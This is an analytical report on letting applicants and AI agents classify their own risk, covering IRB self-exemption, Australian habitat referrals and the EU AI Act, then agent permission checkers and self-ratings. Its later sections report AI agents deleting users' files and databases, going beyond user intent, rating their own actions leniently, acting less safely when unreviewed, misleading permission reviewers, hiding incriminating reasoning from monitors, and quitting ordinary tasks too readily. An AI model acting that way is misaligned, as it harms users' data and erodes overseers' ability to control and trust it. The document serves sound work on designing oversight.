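The usual way to count the cost of a false alarm is to add up the time that people spend on it. OpenAI used a broader calculation for a tool that comments on possible bugs in code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wanted the tool to make the comments with the highest expected value:

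value = *p* × (cost the comment saves) − (cost of checking it) − (1 − *p*) × (damage from a false alarm)

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is correct. The last term covers damage beyond the time spent checking. They accepted a few more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, arguing that people bypass a slow or noisy tool.

For a screen that sends actions to a person, that damage should include less careful reading of later requests. The figures from the 1,053 testers give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a dangerous action comes late in a session, and compare two invented screens:

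| | Flags the dangerous action | Earlier prompts | Person refuses it if flagged | Action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad screen | 95% | More than 50 | 5% | About 5% |
| Narrow screen | 70% | A few | 17% | About 12% |

The narrow screen misses six times as many dangerous actions, yet a dangerous action is more than twice as likely to be stopped under it, because the reviewer is still paying some attention. This comparison assumes that the earlier prompts caused the testers' decline. Either arrangement achieves little if the final reviewer is as inattentive as those testers were.

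Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. The simulated reviewer let through a larger number of dangerous actions when sent every action than when sent only some of them. The result depends on reviewers tiring in this way, which Turan did not test on people.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making an agent send many harmless requests before a dangerous one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

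However, reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. In Yan's study, people who set standing rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who approved every action separately. Part of the gap may arise because some of the most cautious people had already banned certain actions and so never saw those prompts. But the group with fewer prompts stopped less overreach even when the actions blocked automatically by the rules are counted. Fatigue probably contributed little, because the sessions were short. People may have assumed that any request their own rules let through was acceptable.

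## What happens when applicants classify their own projects?

An overloaded regulator can save a lot of time by letting applicants decide how much review their projects need. The best evidence on how well this works comes from two very different systems. In an American trial, researchers filled in a form with fixed questions about their own studies, and the result matched their review board's decision in 81% of the cases the form could settle. In Australia, developers who think a project doesn't need federal review don't have to tell anyone, and 93% of the threatened-species habitat cleared over 17 years was never referred to the federal government for a decision.

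### Why regulators allow it

The main reason to let applicants classify their own projects is to reduce the number that reviewers must handle. Relias Media's *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* describes a review board that gave staff a tool for deciding whether a project was research or an effort to improve a service. Formal submissions fell by 30% in the first year and by another 30% in the second. If the second figure starts from the lower level, submissions fell by about half overall, and the board's staff could spend more time on the rest. But the drop doesn't show that the people who stopped submitting had classified their projects correctly.

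Applicants also know more about their own plans than a regulator does. A researcher knows which questions will be in a survey, and a farmer knows which trees they will cut down. Regulators often lack this information early in screening, so it makes some sense to let applicants decide.

Official reviewers can also be too cautious. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined the policies of 50 leading American research institutions. Federal rules exempt some low-risk studies, such as many surveys and interviews, from the usual ethics review, but many of the institutions put these studies through the same process as riskier ones.

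But applicants have an interest in the answer. *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, from the US government's Office for Human Research Protections, notes that the regulations don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt. The office recommends that researchers not make the decision alone because of the potential conflict of interest. The advice refers to an older version of the rules, but the conflict of interest remains.

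Honest applicants can also misunderstand the rules, and not always in their own favour. *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) quotes a manager at a children's hospital who saw some researchers ask for a review they didn't need and others ask for an exemption when their study needed a review.

The third risk is that an applicant who decides its own project needs no review may not have to file anything, so the regulator has no decision to check.

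### Habitat clearing in Australia

Under Australia's main environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999, anyone proposing a project must refer it to the federal government if it is likely to have a significant impact on a nationally protected species or place. The government then decides whether the project needs assessment and approval. The law lets proponents who think the impact will not be significant go ahead without a referral.

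Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Lots of loss with little scrutiny*, studied the projects that nobody referred by combining satellite data on forest and woodland with maps of where 1,638 threatened species, migratory species and threatened ecological communities occur. Between 2000 and 2017, people cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, an area larger than Tasmania. The researchers compared the clearing with the referrals and report, in The Conversation's *Environment laws have failed to tackle the extinction emergency. Here's the proof*, that 93% of the loss had not gone to the federal government for scrutiny.

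The losses affected 1,390 species, or 85% of the land-based threatened species in the study. The koala lost about a million hectares, and the Mount Cooper striped skink, a lizard, lost a quarter of its potential habitat.

The satellite data can't show which clearings broke the law, so the 93% is not a miss rate. The maps show where a species could live, so some of the cleared land may have had none of the animals. The duty to refer applies only to significant impacts, and many of the clearings may have been too small to count. The law also exempts some long-standing land uses and some forestry.

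Still, the unreferred area is so large that the miss rate was probably high. Suppose that all the clearing that people did refer needed a referral. The share of missed clearing then depends on how much of the unreferred clearing needed one too:

| Unreferred clearing that needed referral | Miss rate, by area |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 87% |

Even if only one hectare in ten of the unreferred clearing needed a referral, proponents would still have failed to refer more than half of the area they should have referred. If some of the referred clearing didn't need a referral, the miss rates would be higher.

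The researchers could only suggest why so few people made referrals. In their article, republished by SBS, they mention the fee, which was A$6,577 for people or companies with annual turnover above A$10 million. They add that people may not have known about the law or may have ignored it. These explanations call for different remedies, but the satellite data don't show which of them apply.

More referrals might not have saved much habitat. The Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024) summarises later University of Queensland research that found threatened species kept losing habitat despite the federal assessment process. Sending a project to the right tier of review helps only if that review can change the project.

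In November 2025, the Australian parliament passed reforms that created a national environmental protection agency, raised the maximum penalties and narrowed an exemption for clearing regrown vegetation. Proponents still decide whether to refer a project. The narrower exemption may matter most to landowners who had correctly believed that they didn't need to refer. The higher penalties matter only to proponents who already knew they had to refer a project or who later learn that they do.

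### Self-declared licences in Brazil

Brazil has gone further and lets some developers obtain a licence by declaration, as with the petrol station in Minas Gerais that got its authorisation in a day. Under the "licence by adhesion and commitment", the authority sets standard conditions in advance, and a developer who declares that the project meets them receives the licence without an individual assessment.

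Several Brazilian states already had such licences when the country adopted a national licensing law, Law 15.190, in August 2025. Congress wanted to allow them for projects with medium as well as low potential to pollute. President Lula vetoed that extension, but Congress overrode the veto in November. The law took effect in February 2026, and opponents have challenged it in the Supreme Court.

The Brazilian system has an advantage over the Australian one because each declaration gives the authority a name, a location and a set of promises that an inspector can check. But the developer has the licence by the time the inspector checks them. If the inspector finds after construction that the site was unsuitable, the damage may already have happened.

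### How often researchers agree with the review board

American universities provide the closest thing to a measured error rate. Their *institutional review boards* are committees that review research on people. A researcher with a new project needs to know whether it counts as research on people and, if so, whether it is low-risk enough to be exempt from the board's usual review.

In 2014 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 research institutions, began testing whether researchers could answer these questions themselves. It built an online form, called a wizard, from the government's decision flowcharts. According to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, the aim was to compare the form's result with a board staff member's decision. If the two agreed often enough, boards could spend more time on riskier research.

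The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, an account by the form's developers, gives the results. Ten universities volunteered and supplied 542 cases, each of which went through both the form and an independent review by the university's board. Researchers needed less than 15 minutes on average to complete the form. It settled only about half of the cases:

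| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The form gave a decision | 264 |
| Flagged for closer review, for example because the study involved children or prisoners | About 160 |
| Flagged because the answers suggested that the researcher had misunderstood the definitions | 120 |

The form's result matched the board's decision in 81% of the 264 decided cases, leaving about 50 disagreements. The developers reviewed each disagreement and found that in at least 10, the university's own policy was stricter than the federal rules. In up to 23 others, the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories. The developers suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94% without these two kinds of disagreement.

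The first adjustment is fair, because the form applied the federal rules correctly. The second is much harder to accept, because misunderstanding the rules is one of the main ways self-classification goes wrong, and a test of it should count that as an error. If only the 10 cases with stricter local policies are recounted as agreements, the figure is about 85%.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, which depends on the direction of the disagreements. The published summary doesn't give that direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the boards had found 60 of the 264 studies not exempt. If all 50 disagreements were studies that the form wrongly exempted, it would have missed 83% of the studies that needed review. If the form had instead wrongly held back all 50, it would have missed none, with the same 81% agreement.

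Some of the disagreements may have been the boards' mistakes, since many institutions review exempt research unnecessarily. The universities also volunteered, so their researchers may have had better training or more interest in the form than researchers elsewhere.

The most useful finding may be that researchers gave confused answers in 120 cases, more than a fifth of the sample. They seemed to have trouble with the basic terms "research" and "human subjects", even though they had advanced training and were answering questions about their own work. The form could at least detect the inconsistency and send the case to the board, whereas a researcher deciding alone would probably not have noticed it.

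The trial also showed that the form didn't adequately check whether a study would collect sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, together with data that could identify participants. A researcher could therefore have answered every question truthfully and still received an exemption by mistake.

In response, the developers added questions about sensitive topics, explained the definitions with contrasting examples, and limited the form to a few common types of study. They also moved the questions that rule out a study to the beginning. In a demonstration, a researcher learned in under four minutes that their project was ineligible. The developers were still running a new comparison with human reviewers when they published their account.

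### From no record to a second description

American universities now use several versions of self-classification, which differ mainly in what happens after the researcher decides. Brown University's *Human Subjects Research Self-Determination Tool* (2021) helps researchers decide whether a project counts as research on people. If the project doesn't count, they normally submit nothing, and the tool's first page instructs them not to send the tool in. This version saves the most work, but the university has no list of decisions to check.

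The University of Virginia's *Human Subject Research Determination* (2019) also lets researchers make the first decision, but holds them responsible if they get it wrong. If the answer is unclear, they must ask the board's office to confirm it. This should help researchers who have doubts, but it does little for those who see nothing unclear because they have misunderstood a definition.

According to UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, can exempt their own studies in certain categories, such as surveys or ordinary teaching methods, but must log in and file the decision so that the university has a record. *The Exempt Self-Determination Process at UCI* (2025) explains that the university's review board delegated these decisions to reduce administrative work and doesn't review them.

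Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes the most thorough checks of the four. The form uses closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and issues the exemption automatically. A long list of exclusions limits which projects can use it, including bans on outside funding and on research involving children, prisoners or the researcher's own subordinates. The department head also has to sign the form.

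The researcher then has 30 days to send a separate written description of the study. The exemption takes effect as soon as the description arrives, before staff read it. Staff then compare the description with the earlier answers and revoke the exemption if the two conflict. Staff would probably catch someone who ticked "no" for sensitive topics but then described interviews about drug use, but they would not catch someone who lied consistently.

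Iowa State may also monitor a study after it starts, using a questionnaire and a meeting. Researchers need a new certificate before making certain changes and must complete the form again every three years. These checks can catch a study that qualified at first but later became riskier, which a single initial decision can't do.

The university plans to reduce or end the written comparison once staff are confident that the form works. That would save time, but the form could become less accurate as researchers, rules and types of study change. Comparing a small random sample each year would take little work and would show whether the form was still giving the right answers.

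### The exception in the EU's AI Act

The same problem arises in the regulation of AI products. The EU's AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and sets stricter requirements for systems with those uses. But Article 6(3) allows a provider, usually the company that developed the system, to decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk.

Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the rule. The system must not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions. The recruitment examples below are only illustrations:

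| Condition | What a recruitment tool might do |
|---|---|
| It performs only a narrow procedural task | Convert CVs to one file format |
| It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Correct the grammar in an interviewer's report |
| It detects patterns or deviations in decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it | Point out that one manager scored candidates unusually low last year |
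| It prepares for an assessment | Translate applications before a recruiter reads them |

A provider can't use the exception for a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. Whether a system does this is a relatively factual question, but the terms "narrow", "preparatory" and "significant" leave room for a provider to choose the convenient answer, much as "maintenance of a minor activity" did for the American officials who approved oil wells.

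The European Commission's draft guidelines are meant to reduce that room. Under them, classification depends on how a company presents its product as well as on its terms of service. A company can't avoid the high-risk rules with a general clause banning high-risk uses if its marketing or technical examples make those uses foreseeable.

The draft also covers splitting, where a provider classifies each part of a system separately. Suppose an AI agent collects job applications, extracts the applicants' qualifications, compares them with the job description and drafts a shortlist. The provider might argue that each step is narrow or preparatory. Under the draft, the provider has to judge the combined system, which helps to decide who gets an interview. If the whole system fails the test, the exception doesn't apply, even if some parts would pass alone.

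A provider that uses the exception must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the EU's data protection bodies objected. The Council and Parliament kept a simpler version in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes registration as crucial for supervision and public accountability and says that national authorities should be able to request the provider's written assessment.

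Registration gives the authorities records to check, which Australia's system lacks. But it covers only providers that admit their system has a listed use. A company that wrongly decides its product has no listed use doesn't register, and the authorities would have to find it some other way.

Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The amendment text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives new powers to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and providers that give it false information risk a fine.

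Nobody can yet measure how well this works. The amendments postponed the obligations for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so providers have had little reason to use the exception.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses points instead of general conditions. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes or supports decisions about people, such as visa applications. Before using such software, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers add up to a score, which places the software in one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as a larger role for human decision-makers. The department must publish the result.

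Some of the answers behind a score are still judgements, even though a score looks more objective than a word like "narrow". A department has to estimate, for instance, how long the effects of a decision will last and whether anyone can reverse them. It also gets a 15% reduction in its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards. A system that scores 55% of the maximum would normally be in level III, which starts just above 50%, but the reduction drops it to level II. The department can therefore lower its system's level by promising precautions, as Danish farmers did, so someone has to check that it takes them.

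Publication makes the individual answers easier to challenge. If a department answers that a visa refusal has only brief effects, an immigration lawyer can object to that answer without disputing the whole classification. But to find out how often departments score their systems too low, someone independent would have to answer the same questions about a sample of systems, as the review boards did in the American trial. That would still leave out any system for which the department never completed the questionnaire.

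### Which safeguards make a difference?

No study has compared these safeguards directly, and the systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which safeguard works best. They also cover very different activities, such as surveying students and clearing forests. But how each safeguard works suggests which kind of error it can reduce.

| System | What an applicant files when choosing less review | Check on the answer |
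|---|---|---|
| Australia | Nothing | Authorities have to discover the project |
| Brown | Normally nothing | No record to check |
| UC Irvine | The decision | The board doesn't review it |
| Iowa State | Answers and a written description | Staff compare them, and may monitor the study later |
| EU AI Act | A short registration | Authorities can request the written reasons |
| Canada | A published score | Outsiders can challenge the answers |

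A duty to file seems the most important check, because the others depend on it. Suppose a university receives 500 self-exemptions in a year and 25 of them are wrong. If staff examined 60 at random, they would find about three of the wrong ones on average and have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. They could also estimate the error rate for all 500. If researchers file nothing, staff have no list to sample, and an outsider has to do something as laborious as matching satellite images to species maps to find errors.

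The sample should be random, because if staff examined only the cases that looked suspicious, a misunderstanding shared by many researchers could continue for years.

Factual questions help applicants avoid honest mistakes. "Will you interview anyone under 18?" is easier to answer correctly than "Is your study low-risk?", and a wrong answer is easier to prove. But the people who write the questions have to think of every important danger in advance. The American form missed sensitive information for this reason, so applicants also need a way to report anything unusual that the questions don't cover.

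Penalties deter applicants who know the rules and are tempted to break them, but only if there is a reasonable chance of getting caught. If skipping a review saves a company A$200,000 and the chance of detection is 1%, the fine would have to exceed A$20 million for skipping to lose money on average. With a 10% chance of detection, the threshold falls to A$2 million, so more inspections can deter as much as a much larger fine.

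Neither does much about people who mistakenly believe they are following the rules, and the confused answers in the American trial suggest there are many of them. Heavy fines may also lead cautious applicants to request reviews they don't need, which would bring back some of the work self-classification was meant to save.

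## Can an agent classify its own actions?

An agent can only partly be relied on to classify its own actions. Like an applicant filling in a form, it often has information about its action that the reviewer lacks, such as what an earlier command returned. But experiments have found that AI models overlook many risks in the tasks they are doing, and that they judge actions more leniently when they have just proposed them. An agent's warning that an action is risky therefore deserves more weight than its assurance that an action is safe.

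### Labels, questions and requests

OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, has the agent label its own actions. It adds a required field called security_risk to every tool that can change something, so the agent must state a risk level with each call. No other model checks the label. According to OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, the possible levels are low, medium, high and unknown. By default, the software asks the user about actions labelled high or unknown and runs the rest.

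Claude Code can also stop and ask the user a question when no rule requires it. Some developers give their agents written guidance on when to do this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces instructions that let an agent go ahead with local, reversible actions, such as running tests. The agent should check with the user before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, such as deleting a branch. To follow this instruction, the agent still has to notice that a command would delete a branch.

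In Codex, the agent has to ask because the sandbox would otherwise stop it, however harmless it thinks the action is.

A wrong judgement has different costs in each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Agent underrates a dangerous action | Agent overrates a harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent labels each action (OpenHands) | The action runs, but the wrong label stays in the log | The user gets an unnecessary prompt |
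| Agent asks when it sees fit (Claude Code's questions) | The action runs unless another safeguard stops it, and no record shows that the agent chose not to ask | The user gets an unnecessary question |
| Agent must ask to cross a boundary (Codex) | The action still needs approval outside the sandbox, but runs inside it | Little changes, because the boundary decides when the agent must ask |

Someone can check a random sample of the labels in the OpenHands log, as with a university's file of self-exemptions.

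An agent can delete people's data when nothing forces it to ask first. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several reports from July 2026 of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol doing this. Matt Shumer, of the company OthersideAI, reported that it wiped nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a live database after the model ran, unprompted, "destructive integration tests". In every case, the user had given the model full access with no sandbox.

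Vaughan found no reports of deletions with the sandbox on. This is weak evidence that the sandbox prevents them, since nobody knows how many people used each mode, and people who choose full access may give the agent riskier tasks. But the deletion reports fit OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which found that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

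### Signs of self-knowledge

The best evidence from real use is in Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, which included 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

Of Claude's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

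Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions, and may be responding to product features such as plan mode. Complex tasks also tend to take longer, which gives an agent more chances to ask. The study doesn't show how often Claude should have asked and didn't, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

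Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state, to predict the risk level of the model's next tool call. It was right for 90.3% of calls by OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 88.5% of calls by Google's Gemma. However, most calls were low-risk, so always predicting low risk would have been right at least 80% of the time for either model. The probe did poorly at identifying medium-risk calls. Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model would report the risk if asked.

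### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

A model can know that a kind of action is dangerous and still take it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with 328 risky situations and simulated tools. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The models dated from 2023 to 2025:

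| Test | Share passed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Recognise the risk in a general description | Over 98% for all |
| Recognise the risk in the record of an agent's steps | 60–88% |
| Avoid the risk when acting as the agent | 5–26% |

These figures make the gap look larger than it probably is in ordinary work. Every situation was risky, so a model that answered "risky" to everything would have passed the first two tests. The situations also came from runs in which agents had already done something dangerous, which helps explain the low scores on the third test.

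Tang and colleagues found that telling agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be careful raised the share of situations they handled safely from 18% to 55%. The share reached 80% when a separate call to the same model criticised each proposed action. For GPT-4o, the figures were 9%, 54% and 72%. The critic also received a simplified description of the situation, so separating it from the agent may not explain the whole improvement.

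Newer models do better but still miss a lot. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, gave 20 models 1,249 partly completed tasks and asked for the next step. They varied one feature of a task at a time. For example, an agent that had to shut down a computer at midnight might find video-editing software running on it, or an intensive-care monitor. In some tasks the agent could do what the user asked safely, while in others any way of doing it would cause harm:

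| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, at 16.9%. The leading models usually found a safe way if there was one, but were much worse at realising that they should not do the task as requested.

Unsafe actions most often occurred when the agent had not recognised the risk in its reasoning. A self-rating would be least useful in these cases, because an agent can't report a risk it hasn't noticed. Recognising the risk helped but didn't guarantee a safe action. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, spelled out the consequences in its reasoning, about half of its actions were still unsafe.

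Agents were also less careful when nobody could review the action first. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed that review from the scenario. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them (52%). In one scenario, the user gave advance approval to share customers' personal data and then became unavailable, so the agent was arguably authorised to go ahead. The result is still a reason not to rely on self-ratings in unattended runs, where there are few other protections.

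OpenAI's own scores suggest that models ask more reliably when someone has told them what to ask about. In the GPT-5.6 tests, 1.00 is a perfect score:

| Model | Ask before a financial transaction | Ask before other actions that need confirmation | Avoid overwriting the user's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
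| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

In the first two tests, the model had a written policy on when to ask. In the third, it had to notice the user's changes, which OpenAI had placed in the way of the task. The tests also differ in other ways, so the written policy may not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received about half as many flags for seriously misaligned behaviour.

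### Going easy on their own work

A model that recognises a risk in someone else's action may underrate it in its own. For *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions in two settings. In one, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other, it appeared as the model's own earlier output, or the model rated it in the same reply that produced it.

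Some of the actions were changes to code, which the researchers could test. In a new conversation, a model rated a working change above a broken one in about 99% of pairs. When it rated its own change in the same reply, this fell to 89%, mainly because it gave broken changes higher scores. In another test, planted instructions led a model to write code with a security flaw, and the model became five times as likely to approve that code.

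Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak was its own. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the action's position in the conversation, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. In OpenHands, the agent fills in the risk field as it writes the action, which resembles the setting with the worst results for code. Khullar and colleagues did not test OpenHands, and their tasks were simpler than a long coding session.

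The bias is also easy to miss. It was much weaker when models rated another model's actions, even when those actions were presented as their own. A company that tested self-ratings on a fixed set of examples could therefore wrongly conclude that they were reliable. A simple remedy is to have a model rate the action in a new conversation, as Claude Code and Codex do with their separate reviewers.

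### When the agent is simply mistaken

An agent can also rate an action honestly and still be wrong because it misunderstands what it is about to affect. Anthropic treats this as a separate cause of dangerous actions. The agent may think a shared resource is only for testing, or that someone else's branch is its own. In one internal case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

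If that agent had rated the risk, it would probably have answered "low", because it believed the job was the user's. More thought about the dangers of cancelling jobs wouldn't have revealed who owned the job. The mistake that made the action dangerous would also have made the rating wrong, so the rating would have added no protection. A program that looks up the owner could catch the error because it doesn't rely on what the agent believes.

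The same applies to Wu and colleagues' tasks, which are built around project tools that do more than their names suggest. An agent that judges such a command by its name will underestimate its effects.

### Why Claude Code's checker doesn't read the agent's explanation

An agent's explanation can mislead a separate reviewer in the same way. For example, the agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Anthropic therefore doesn't show the agent's explanation to the permission checker. The checker doesn't see the results of earlier commands either.

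Anthropic compared three versions:

| What the checker read | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and agent's actions | The version Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and command results | Worse on the test set of real overeager actions |
| Agent's actions only | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested |

Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence over the decision. The test supports that explanation only modestly, because its set of overeager actions had 52 cases, Anthropic published no figures for the two rejected versions, and it added the messages and the command results at the same time. The command results may not have been the problem, since they reduced misses in the November tests on vague requests once the user's limits were clear.

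OpenAI also separates the Codex reviewer from the agent, which is under pressure to finish the task, but the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

Private reasoning may not be a reliable substitute for those messages. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring.

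### Letting the rating raise the tier but not lower it

One way to use a self-rating without trusting it too much is to let it raise the tier of review but never lower it:

final tier = the stricter of the screen's tier and the agent's rating

If an agent warns that a routine-looking command is dangerous, the command gets more review. But a deletion the agent labels "low" still gets whatever review the screen requires, and the same is true if the agent labels every action "low".

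OpenHands lets a developer combine the agent's label with fixed rules that look for dangerous commands, and the software then uses the highest rating. If the rules return "high" and the agent rates the action "low", the user gets a prompt. OpenHands recommends adding such rules because attackers can manipulate a model or disguise a command. By default, however, if the rules return "unknown" and the agent rates the action "low", the software ignores the "unknown" and runs the action. A developer has to change a setting to prevent this.

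OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar rule for outside tools. Codex always asks for approval if a tool's maker has labeled it destructive, even if the maker has also labeled it read-only.

A missing label shouldn't count as evidence of safety. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that outside servers offer to agents and estimated that 90% of the destructive ones run without a confirmation step on the server. About 70% also have no label marking them as destructive, though the plausible range is 43% to 88%. Some other tools require confirmation but let the agent supply it by filling in a field, so the agent in effect approves its own action.

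### The cost of asking too often

The rule has no limit on how many warnings an agent can give. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and its checker has the error rates that Anthropic reported in March. The checker would miss 17 harmful actions and raise about 400 false alarms. Suppose also that the agent warns about five of the 17:

| Acceptable actions the agent also warns about | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per harmful action caught |
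|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 100 | 20 |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 200 |
| 5% | About 5,000 | 1,000 |

If every warning went to a person, even the 1% rate would more than triple the number of false alarms. Reviewers might then read each prompt less carefully, and the five extra catches could disappear.

The opposite rule, which lets a low rating cancel a block, is less useful here. It could remove at most 400 false alarms, and it would put the checker's 83 correct blocks at risk. An overeager agent usually proposes an action because it thinks the action is reasonable, so it would probably give many of those 83 blocked actions a low rating too.

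The best experiment on stopping too often is encouraging but limited. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks. They instructed the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another AI model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3:

| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
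|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Across all the models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the agents only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17, so they also needed to know when to quit.

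But Bonagiri and colleagues used tasks with vague instructions and serious risks, where quitting was often the right decision. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of them with almost no loss of helpfulness, probably because it had been handling many of them badly. In ordinary work, an agent can rarely rule out every bad consequence, so the same instruction could stop a lot of harmless work.

Developers also have reasons to discourage unnecessary questions. OpenAI has tested its models for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it groups with deceptive behaviours. That is reasonable if the questions are pointless, but training an agent to ask fewer questions could suppress some useful warnings.

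A warning causes much less delay and interruption if it raises the action by only one tier. An action that would have run unchecked could go to the permission checker, which takes a few seconds and doesn't interrupt the user. The user would get a prompt only if the checker also found a problem or lacked a fact that only the user could supply. In that case, a specific question is better than a request for approval. From "Should I delete the branches on the shared server too?", the user can see what might be lost, and the answer gives the checker the limit it was missing.

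## How would a screening rule for agent actions work in practice?

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to look after its servers. A user asks it to find out why the order-tracking service keeps failing in the test environment, a copy of the shop's systems where staff try out changes. The user also asks it to fix the fault and free up disk space. The agent proposes to read a log, edit a file, restart the service, delete a colleague's data and email a customer. The shop and its costs are invented, but the error rates below come from published tests.

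### A rule in six steps

1. The company and the user state the scope before the run starts.
2. An action skips review if it is in scope and belongs to an excluded category. The company excludes a category only on a record of past reviewed actions and what happened after them.
3. Certain circumstances cancel the exclusion, and so does a warning from the agent.
4. The exclusion also stops applying once the total reaches a cap.
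5. Every other action goes to a permission checker, which allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.
6. People audit a random sample of the actions that skipped review.

For this task, the scope could allow the agent to read the tracking service's logs, change its settings and restart it, all within the test environment. The agent could also delete the user's test files, but it would need approval to send anything to a customer. Because the scope sets conditions instead of listing files, the user doesn't have to know in advance what the agent will find.

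A company can write much of this once and reuse it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and how much it can transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Payroll suits this approach because the task hardly changes from month to month. The shop's repairs vary more, so its users would have to add some limits for each task.

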